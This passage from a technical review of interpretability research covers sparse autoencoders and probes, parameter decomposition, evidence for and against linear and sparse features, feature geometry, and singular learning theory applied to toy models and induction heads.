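Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments test the wrong claim. Even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into meaningful features, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Another commenter added that the model's concept of "harmful", for example, may differ slightly from the dataset's. An autoencoder that correctly found the model's version would then do worse than a probe trained on the dataset's version.

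One DeepMind result is harder to explain this way. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, without limiting it to a few features. This probe also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information relevant to harmful intent, whether or not "harmful" is one of the model's own concepts.

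Marks sees more promise in tasks where researchers lack the data to train a probe. In one experiment, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, but in its training data profession always went together with gender. He and his colleagues removed the classifier's reliance on gender by switching off the relevant autoencoder features, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also works well here, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

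The two sides ended up closer than they began. A member of the DeepMind team compared sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which can suggest hypotheses but do not find the "true representational directions" of a model. Marks mostly agreed, and accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of features should lower their expectations. The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. During the project, the team had used them to discover quickly that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find similar faults in their own datasets, but then found that ordinary probes could reveal the same faults.

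By 2026 sparse autoencoders were a standard instrument with well-known faults. Researchers used them to compare image models and to estimate how many features a network holds, and built transcoders and crosscoders on the same principle. Barez and colleagues list dead features, duplicates and absorption, in which a general feature falls silent wherever a more specific one takes over. They also list instability, meaning that autoencoders with different random starting weights learn different features from the same activations. By the Conjecture researchers' reasoning, that is a sign that at least some of the features are wrong. (The next section discusses evidence that some features are not single directions at all, which no choice of settings would fix.)

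### Splitting the weights instead

A list of features does not explain what the weights do with them. In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, including Sharkey, proposed to decompose the weights directly. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of components of the same length:

θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

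Many sums would satisfy this equation, so training adds two more conditions. The first is that only a few components should matter for any one input. To enforce this, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the top few and runs the network with those alone. The output should hardly change. The second condition is that each component should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank.

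The toy model of superposition is a convenient test because researchers know the correct answer in advance. In the pentagon, the network uses only one column of W to store each feature, so the method should find five components, each containing a different column of W and zeros elsewhere. Braun and colleagues recovered such components, which pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were somewhat too small.

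The method required a lot of compute because every component is as large as the whole network, and its results were sensitive to the training settings. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced a version that requires less compute and splits each weight matrix into pieces of rank one. During training, it predicts which pieces matter for an input and randomly weakens the rest to check that the output does not depend on them. By 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* had applied the approach to language models. Outside researchers have tested it much less than they have tested sparse autoencoders.

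### What a known answer can prove

If a method cannot find a toy model's five features in two dimensions, there is little reason to trust it with millions. Success on a toy model is much weaker evidence, because the toy data usually satisfies the method's assumptions. The Conjecture researchers built their artificial activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. They could not determine whether a language model's activations have that structure.

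The researchers also used the toy data to predict what success should look like in a real model. The predictions failed, so they knew that something was wrong with the autoencoders, the training or the assumptions, but could not tell which.

The supposed answer that a method is tested against can also be wrong. Braun and colleagues tested parameter decomposition on their compressed-computation network, but Bhagat and colleagues found that this network probably did not work as its designers believed. The toy model of superposition is less prone to this error because its task and weights are simple enough to check by hand, but it only stores features and reads them back.

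Some researchers have tried to make test models that are realistic but have a known answer by training transformers to follow a prescribed algorithm. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks* describes models in which each step of the algorithm should correspond to particular parts of the network. It uses a stricter version of an earlier training method, which had let models use other parts as well. None of these tests shows whether a tool reports meaningful features where the network has learned none. Checking that requires a control such as Heap and colleagues' random transformers, and the usual interpretability scores failed it.

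## Whether features are sparse, independent and linear

Researchers who apply the toy model of superposition to language models assume that real features are one-dimensional, sparse and mostly independent, like those in the toy data. They also assume that these features exist whether or not anyone finds them. Researchers have tested the assumption of one-dimensionality the most, because it is part of the linear representation hypothesis.

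### The Othello test

The transformer trained on Othello moves seemed at first to count against the hypothesis that features are linear, because only a nonlinear probe could read the board from its activations. When its creators edited the activations to match a different board, the model played moves that were legal on the new board, so it was using the information the probe had found. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes this as moderate evidence, at the time, for a truly nonlinear representation.

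Nanda found the linear code by looking at individual neurons. On odd moves, one neuron responded to white on D1 and black on E2, and on even moves it responded to the reverse. The model plays both sides, so it records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for that player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's. The value for a black piece that stays where it is then alternates between +1 and −1 each turn and averages to zero, so a linear probe for "black" finds nothing in that direction. A nonlinear probe can recover the color by combining the value with whose turn it is.

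Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the probes:

| Method | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0% |
| Guessing each square's most likely state | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
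| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

They could also flip a piece by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer. The model's predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier, more complicated editing method and 2.72 with no edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that, from about halfway through the network, a linear representation of the board influences the model's moves.

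Nanda knew of Olah's prediction of a linear code only second-hand, and nobody had predicted that the code would use "mine" and "yours". The test is still a good one, because the new probe worked on games it had not seen and failed on an untrained network. The result supports linearity but not superposition, because the Othello board's 64 squares, with three states each, need no more than 192 directions, and the model has 512 dimensions. The linear code is also only part of what the model does, since late in the game the model often works out the legal moves before it has computed the full board.

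### Circles and curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction to represent. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations, grouped similar learned directions, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In some of these reconstructions, the days of the week or the months of the year lay in order on a circle.

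To see what such a code can do, put December at (1, 0) and turn by 30 degrees for each month:

| Month | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| December | 0° | (1, 0) |
| March | 90° | (0, 1) |
| April | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| June | 180° | (−1, 0) |
| September | 270° | (0, −1) |
| November | 330° | (0.87, −0.5) |

If the months are spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle, with November at 330 degrees, adding five months is a turn of 150 degrees. That reaches 480 degrees, which is the same position as 120, or April. When Engels and colleagues moved a model's hidden state around the circle during such problems, its answers changed as predicted, so the model uses the circle to calculate.

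No single direction can represent the months this way. The first coordinate, for example, is zero for both March and September. Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. By this definition, the circle can't be split into two ordinary features, one for each coordinate. The coordinates are not independent, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, and they do occur together, since both are non-zero for most months.

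One could also describe the circle as twelve overlapping features. A neuron whose input weights point in December's direction gets 1 for December and at most 0.87 for any other month, so with a bias of −0.9 it fires only for December. This description is correct, but it omits the order of the months, which the addition depends on.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar case in 2025. When a Claude model continues text with a fixed line width, it tracks how many characters the current line contains, and it represents these counts along a curve that bends through several dimensions. The curve makes neighboring counts such as 40 and 41 easier to tell apart than a straight line would. It also preserves the order of the counts and uses fewer dimensions than a separate perpendicular direction for each count, which would lose that order. A sparse autoencoder splits the curve into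 features, each active for a range of counts.

Engels and colleagues distinguish two claims within the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that every feature lies along a line, and the second is that activations are sparse sums of features. Features that form circles or curves contradict only the first claim.

### Codes that depend on size

A stronger counterexample came from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time into a state of fixed size. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat a sequence, and found that the smallest ones recorded a token's position by the size of its contribution to the state. As a simplified example, suppose the only tokens are a and b, and the network adds the first token at full strength and the second at one tenth:

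| Sequence | Amount of a | Amount of b | Is the second token a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b b | 0 | 1.1 | no |
| b a | 0.1 | 1 | yes |
| a b | 1 | 0.1 | no |
| a a | 1.1 | 0 | yes |

As the amount of "a" in the state rises, the right answer to "is the second token a?" goes from no to yes, back to no and then to yes again. No weighted sum with one threshold can reproduce that pattern, so no direction in the state represents "the second token is a". The network has to find the largest part, subtract it and then magnify the rest.

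This is a real but limited failure of the hypothesis. The larger recurrent networks in the same study learned linear codes. A transformer also has less need to compress a sequence this tightly, because its attention heads can access earlier tokens.

### Storing a feature and reading it

Even if a network stores its features as a weighted sum of directions, the next layer may not be able to read them with another weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues treated the two as going together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separated them. If feature j has the value z_j and the direction a_j, a linear probe b_i reads feature i as

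b_i · Σ_j z_j a_j = Σ_j z_j (b_i · a_j)

The reading is accurate if b_i · a_i is close to 1 and b_i · a_j is close to 0 for every other feature. The directions a_i need not be nearly perpendicular. For example, if "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6), their dot product is 0.8. But the probe (1, −4/3) has a dot product of 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy", and the probe (0, 5/3) has a dot product of 0 with "cat" and 1 with "happy".

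Garg and colleagues then asked how many dimensions a layer needs to hold n features if at most k are active at once and every reading must be accurate to within a fixed error:

| How the features are read | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Any method | order k log(n/k) is enough |
| Linear probes | at least order (k²/log k) · log(n/k) |
| Linear probes | order k² log n is enough |

With ten active features out of a million, these formulas give about 115, 500 and 1,400 dimensions, ignoring constants. The k² arises because interference adds up, so if k features are active, each can contribute only about 1/k of the permitted error. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow as k².

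For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues used a theorem that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Every large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes. A result from graph theory then shows that many features must interfere with a single feature at once, all in the same direction. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe does not help much.

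The result still supports superposition, because the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its dimensions. It also makes the claim that features can be read linearly much more demanding than the claim that they are stored linearly. But the result covers the worst possible combination of active features. For typical combinations, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that about k log n dimensions are enough to detect which features are present.

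### How sparse features have to be

All of these guarantees fail when too many features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue point to the corners of a triangle, and a colour is a sum of the three directions with weights between 0 and 1. A dark red with weights (1/3, 0, 0) has the same position as a salmon pink with weights (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the three directions may be active, each point represents only one colour, but salmon and white can't be represented because they need all three.

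It is hard to check whether a language model's features are this sparse. Templeton and colleagues found fewer than 300 active features on a typical token, but they trained their autoencoder with a penalty on activity, which would have pushed it towards a sparse description anyway.

Some properties are clearly not sparse, such as the number of characters since the last line break, which always has a value. Elhage and colleagues themselves contrast two cases from the brain. Visual neurons have to represent white noise, which contains every spatial frequency at once, whereas an arm can reach for only one of several distant targets at a time. Superposition would suit the targets much better than the frequencies. Researchers therefore have to establish sparsity for each kind of feature, and a model probably contains both sparse and non-sparse features.

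### Features that occur together

If features are independent and equally common, swapping the directions of any two, such as "January" and "algebra", does not change the loss. But in language models, related features tend to lie close together, and the months form a circle in calendar order. In a 2024 forum post, Jake Mendel argued that the superposition hypothesis does not explain such meaningful arrangements, so a theory of features needs something more. Several papers in 2026 traced these arrangements to features that occur together.

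*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) kept the toy model but replaced its artificial data. The inputs record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, so the features are known but their correlations are those of real text. The network learned to use some of the interference. Suppose the word "Christmas" adds 0.8 to the network's output for "Christmas", "December" adds 0.4, and the bias subtracts 0.4. The output is then 0.8 if both words are present, 0.4 if only "Christmas" is, and zero if only "December" is, so "December" helps the network recover "Christmas" when both appear.

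In the trained network, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were almost unreadable alone but fairly readable in real passages. Interference made "Beatles" easier to read in 81 per cent of the passages that contained it. The months formed a circle, and a purely linear decoder could recover them almost perfectly. Words with related meanings also formed clusters when the network had few dimensions or when weight decay kept its weights small. Weight decay favours this solution because it has a smaller sum of squared weights. Giving each of 10,000 words a direction of length 1 makes that sum 10,000, while projecting them onto the 1,000 most useful dimensions makes it 1,000.

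The original account, in which the ReLU filters out interference, still covers most words. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. The balance also depends on the number of dimensions. Given twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and gave each feature its own dimension when it had twelve.

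Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically. They started from word embeddings trained on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Earlier work had shown that these embeddings follow the main eigenvectors of a matrix M, where

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their individual probabilities. For the months, M_ij depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are. Each row of the matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves. The slowest wave completes one cycle a year. Its sine and cosine give each month two coordinates, which place the months on a circle.

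Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions. If the association between months falls by a factor of e for every two months between them, the wave that repeats twice a year has a little under two thirds of the amplitude of the yearly wave, and the one that repeats three times has a little under half. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the same theory predicts an open curve with ripples, much like the one in Gurnee and colleagues' counting task. The predicted shapes matched those found in both word embeddings and large language models.

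Karkada and colleagues deleted all the information about how often months appear together, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theorem to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, from the symmetries of major and minor chords.

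Text statistics alone can produce a circle, so finding one does not prove that the model calculates with it. Engels and colleagues' interventions provide evidence that models do calculate with the circles for days and months. Not every circle or map comes from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. It learned the cities' coordinates anyway, because the task required them. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered its accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them lowered it to 22 per cent.

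Ivanov and colleagues likewise distinguish interference caused by a lack of space from overlaps that reflect real structure in the data. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure that weights each overlap by how often the two features are active together. Two features that overlap by 0.9 but never occur together score zero, while two that overlap by 0.1 and occur together in a tenth of inputs score 0.01. However, the measure leaves out the false reading that an active feature causes in an absent one, which the toy model's loss includes.

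### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Superposition explains polysemantic neurons as the result of a model having more features than neurons, but in 2023 Lecomte and colleagues showed that features can also come to share a neuron by chance. They trained small autoencoders with at least as many neurons as features, and either penalized the neurons' activity or added noise to it.

At the start, random weights connect every feature weakly to every neuron. The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same amount, so the small ones reach zero first and the feature ends up on the neuron where it started strongest. Sometimes two features start strongest on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere with each other and training separates them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and both features stay on that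 neuron.

A network with 100 features and 1,000 neurons has 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting on the same neuron. About five pairs will start that way, and about half of those will have opposite signs. The network therefore ends up with two or three polysemantic neurons, although hundreds of others are unused. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of polysemantic ones.

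A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Jermyn and colleagues' networks also support this, because they often mixed features in the same neuron despite having twice as many neurons as features. Nobody has yet measured how many of the polysemantic neurons in a language model arose by accident.

### What counts as a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. Features can still share a neuron by accident, but this is a small problem for the definition if the network is large enough, because such accidents become rare once the number of neurons far exceeds the square of the number of features. Bricken and colleagues' finding that training on cross-entropy can favour neurons with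 several meanings is harder to reconcile with the definition. Garg and colleagues define a feature much more loosely, as any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not a model represents it.

Lewis Smith, who later led DeepMind's test of autoencoders for detecting harmful prompts, questioned whether a complete list of features exists at all. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), he accepts that models represent some things linearly but doubts the stronger hypothesis that features are the basic units of everything a model computes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program shows how that hypothesis could fail. The program tends to bring its queen out early, but nothing in its code represents this tendency, which results from many other rules working together. Someone who searched the program for a "queen out early" feature would find none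 and might wrongly conclude that it had no such tendency. A researcher who tried to rule out deception by checking a list of features could make the same mistake.

Smith's objection is separate from whether features are linear. A model could represent everything explicitly but nonlinearly, or it could represent many things linearly and still have important tendencies that no feature represents.

Defenders of the linear hypothesis can reply that it never required one-dimensional features. The 2022 paper has an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?" In 2024, Olah wrote that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a stronger feature gives a longer vector. Under this definition, a circle of months can be a single two-dimensional feature, so Engels and colleagues' result does not count against the hypothesis.

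The larger hypothesis risks being impossible to disprove. If a feature may have any shape and any number of dimensions, then a network's entire activation vector is one feature, and the hypothesis holds for every network. A rule such as Engels and colleagues' test for reducible features prevents this. The small recurrent networks are still counterexamples under such a rule, because the length of a vector there shows a token's position instead of its strength. But researchers can still respond to a failed linear probe by looking for a different feature, as they did with Othello.

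Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who also proved the bound on linear reading, tried to make the hypothesis easier to refute in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions and that the features' values can be recovered from those sums. They prove that if features occur in enough different combinations, the decomposition is essentially unique. Any smaller set of features that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features for at least one input.

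Their theory predicts that a small autoencoder, which has too few directions for every feature, will learn the most common features rather than blends of them. They compare this to someone with a small vocabulary who often sees a tree beside a pavement. A single word for both would save space, but describing a tree alone would then take a second word meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more useful.

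Three predictions follow, and Peng and colleagues tested them with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger autoencoders keep many of the features that smaller ones learn | About 70% of features at size 4,096 had matches at all five larger sizes |
| Autoencoders trained on different text share features | 26 to 59% shared, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
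| Large autoencoders learn both general and specific features | In three hierarchies, every level was recovered best at one of the two largest sizes |

The last result is the most surprising, and the test could easily have come out differently. Researchers had often seen more specific features replace a general one as an autoencoder grew. Here, the general feature sometimes returned when the autoencoder grew larger still.

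This result does not settle the matter, since about 30 per cent of the features lacked a match at one or more of the larger sizes. Autoencoders might also agree because of regularities in the text. Heap and colleagues' untrained networks, which gave equally interpretable features, would be a good comparison. The theory also assumes that no small group of features adds up to zero, but on a perfect circle December and June do, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Karkada and colleagues' ripples could remove this conflict. In the wave that goes round twice a year, December and June have the same position, so their sum is no longer zero. Whether the months count as separate features in this theory therefore depends on how large the ripples are.

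## Singular learning theory and its two test problems

Induction heads and the toy model of superposition have also become test problems for singular learning theory, which makes no assumptions about features. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, set out the theory in a 2009 book. It applies algebraic geometry to models in which many settings of the parameters compute the same function, such as neural networks. For example, if a neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs, doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged. Counting parameters therefore overestimates how complex a trained network is.

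Daniel Murfet and the research organisation Timaeus have led much of the work that applies singular learning theory to interpretability. Murfet, a mathematician, was at the University of Melbourne before he joined Timaeus.

### Complexity as volume

To measure the complexity of a solution, take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Here are three simple losses with two parameters, u and v:

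| Loss | Region where the loss is at most ε | λ | Share left when ε falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | a disc | 1 | 25% |
| (u + v)² | a strip | 1/2 | 50% |
| (u + v)⁴ | a wider strip | 1/4 | 71% |

The data determine both parameters in the first case, but only their sum in the other two. If the data determine all d parameters of a model and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is d/2. Directions in which the loss stays flat or rises very slowly make λ smaller.

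Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability instead of choosing one. After n samples, the probability of a region (its share of the posterior) is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest average loss in the region. The first term is smaller when the fit is better, and the second comes from volume. With n samples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best keep much probability. They fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

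Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 2. With n samples, the lower loss raises the log odds of the complex solution by 0.01n, and the higher λ reduces them by 2 log n. At 500 samples these terms are 5 and 12.4, so the simple solution is more probable. The terms are equal when n/log n = 200, which is at about 1,460 samples. By 1,720 samples the complex solution is ten times as probable, so the posterior shifts quickly from the simple solution to the complex one, as in a phase transition.

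### Pentagons and hexagons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this account on a network whose solutions they could write down. They assumed that every input contains exactly one feature, the limit of very rare features, and derived an exact formula for the loss. With two dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the loss has no slope in any direction. In the pentagon, the vectors have length 1.170 and the biases are −0.282, which fits the networks trained in 2022.

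Their main case has six features, so the network has 18 parameters, twelve in W and six biases. In the hexagon, the only change that doesn't affect the loss is a rotation of the whole shape, so λ is 17/2. In the pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits, which leaves 14 fixed directions and a λ of 7.

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth output always zero | 7 | 0.06874 |
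| Pentagon, sixth output fixed at the feature's average of 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict that the posterior would move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. They drew weights from the posterior with a standard sampling algorithm, using ten datasets for each sample size, and counted the corners of each shape. The shift occurred between 600 and 700 samples.

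The agreement is good, but it depends on more than loss and λ. With the table's values, those two alone would put the change at about 445 samples. The formula also has smaller terms, which Chen and colleagues treated as constants. A difference of less than 3 between the two solutions' constants would be enough to move the change to 600 samples. The theory is exact only for very large samples, so it was not obvious beforehand that it would work with a few hundred.

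The results for gradient descent were more mixed. Chen and colleagues started some runs close to a square and 400 others at random draws from the posterior for 100 samples. The loss levelled off at the values they had calculated for polygons and their variants. When it dropped, the estimated λ generally rose. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon and then to the pentagon with the averaged sixth output. But they never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the change they had predicted well for the posterior.

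They therefore proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If gradient descent moves from one solution to another, the posterior should also shift from the first to the second at some sample size. Their calculations supported this for all but two of the transitions they saw, and the result for those two was unclear.

But the hypothesis compares only two solutions at a time, which makes it easier to satisfy. The pentagon with the averaged output has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss. Based on the main terms of the formula, the hexagon therefore has a higher posterior probability at every sample size, yet gradient descent reached that pentagon.

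### Induction heads as a stage of training

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate it with a method that Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023. Starting from the trained weights w*, a program takes many small gradient steps with random noise added, while a penalty keeps it near the start. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at w*)

where β sets how strongly the program favours low loss. If the surroundings are flat, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

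Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this to a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters, to allow a comparison with Anthropic's results. They estimated λ throughout training and marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model within each stage:

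| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning appeared |
| 5 | after 17,000 | No significant change found |

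The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions in stage 2, before the circuit was visible in their attention patterns. Previous-token attention developed before induction, perhaps because it helps with common phrases even without induction. In Bietti and colleagues' artificial data, by contrast, the previous-token part of the circuit formed last.

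The boundaries came from λ alone, so their match with the formation of the induction circuit is informative. This match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Hoogland and colleagues searched for matching changes after they had the boundaries. They also did not show that changes in λ cause changes in the model.

In stage 3, the estimated λ fell, whereas the transitions that the theory describes normally raise it. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. They suggest a possible cause for a similar fall in a second transformer, which they trained to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. Many of its layer-normalisation weights went to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other weights.

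### One head at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, refined the measurement in two ways. They varied the weights of one head while holding the rest of the network fixed, to get a λ for that head. They also measured the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

Heads of the same type had similar λ curves over training. When the researchers clustered the curves with a standard algorithm, the groups matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, the induction heads ended with a lower λ than the heads that memorise many phrases (multigrams). This makes sense if λ measures complexity, because one short rule describes induction, while a list of phrases needs an entry for each phrase.

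The model had two induction heads with almost the same final λ on ordinary text. On code, one had a clearly higher λ, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it specialised in patterns common in code. They then removed each head and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. As expected, these involved more punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher λ on code than for the other head.

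### Changing the text to change the circuit

A more detailed measurement connects single tokens to single heads. *Structural Inference* (2025), by Garrett Baker and colleagues, introduced it under the name susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a system responds to a small push. Here the push is a slight increase in how often one token appears in one context, and the response is a change in how freely a head's weights can vary. For head C and token y in context x, the susceptibility is

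χ = −Cov(rise in average loss, loss on y − average loss)

where the covariance runs over random small changes to the head's weights. Suppose three such changes raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss on the token then exceeds the average by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The covariance is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. A negative value means that disturbing this head harms the token more than most.

Baker and colleagues estimated these values for about 164,000 tokens per dataset in a small language model. They arranged the values in a matrix, with a row for each head and a column for each token, and split it into pairs of patterns, each with one pattern across heads and one across tokens. The second pair linked the heads of the induction circuit to repeated text.

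Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reversed the calculation to find what change in the training text would produce a desired change in the heads. A small change in the text, dh, changes the heads by dμ = χ dh, so they solved for the text change with dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix χ. In a model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to the tokens this method picked out made the induction circuit form earlier, while giving them less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it.

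Chen, Luo and Pan also used ordinary influence functions to choose texts that sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads in the larger Pythia models. The susceptibility result therefore shows that susceptibilities find useful text, but it is not evidence for singular learning theory over other methods.

In a second experiment, which relied on the theory more directly, transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were balanced. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The string "())(" passes the second rule but not the first.

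When two solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore gave more weight to strings that should raise the unwanted rule's λ relative to that of the other rule. When they retrained networks on the new mixture, the share that learned each rule shifted as intended. The selected strings also made sense, since they were almost nested or had almost equal counts.

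### A known circuit in a larger model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a harder test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They are at the University of California, Los Angeles, and did not develop these methods. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, completes nested brackets of several types. The model predicts the right closing bracket about 60 per cent of the time.

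They first found the circuit by removing and editing parts of the model, without using any geometry. It consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. One group tracks which brackets are still open. When the researchers deleted the directions that carry this information, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while deleting random directions left it at about 60.

They then compared each component's geometry with how much removing it changed the model's predictions. Besides λ, they measured curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights, summed over all directions.

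| What they compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Estimated λ and effect of removal, fully trained model | 0.64 |
| The same, on brackets in natural text | 0.16 |
| Changes in curvature and in the component's own effect during training | 0.51 |
| Changes in curvature and in the typical component's effect | 0.50 |
| Changes in curvature and in a random other component's effect | 0.26 |

The agreement in the first row is encouraging, but the drop to 0.16 on natural text suggests that it may not extend far beyond the artificial task. However, Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for natural text. The last three rows show that curvature mostly follows a trend across the whole model. It predicts a component's own effect barely better than it predicts the average effect.

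λ itself is closer to a count of how many directions the data fix. Changes in that count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by growing stronger along directions that are already fixed, which a count cannot register. The count also had no natural stopping point. The curvature fell off gradually from one direction to the next, so the number of fixed directions kept rising as they made the test more sensitive.

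The researchers also found a problem with the usual estimates. In a model of this size, the standard sampling program moved each weight by several times its typical magnitude, far enough to change the model's predictions. With a penalty strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the penalty.

Ji and colleagues therefore accepted only changes to the weights that barely affected the predictions. Within that range the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and in a typical case everything beyond ordinary curvature contributed about 0.03 per cent of the estimate. This matters because the theory's claim to novelty depends on losses that are not quadratic. The sampler that made larger changes to the weights did detect something beyond curvature. Most of it was another model-wide trend, but it also partly tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched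 bracket, which no local measure tracked.

These results come from one model and one artificial task, and they do not directly apply to the small transformers. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, standard measures of curvature did not reveal the boundaries that λ showed.

### Known answers as tests

Ji and colleagues could recognise these weaknesses because they had an independent account of what each component does. The toy model allows a stronger check because its solutions and their λ values are known exactly. Researchers needed those exact values to tell that gradient descent was missing a transition.

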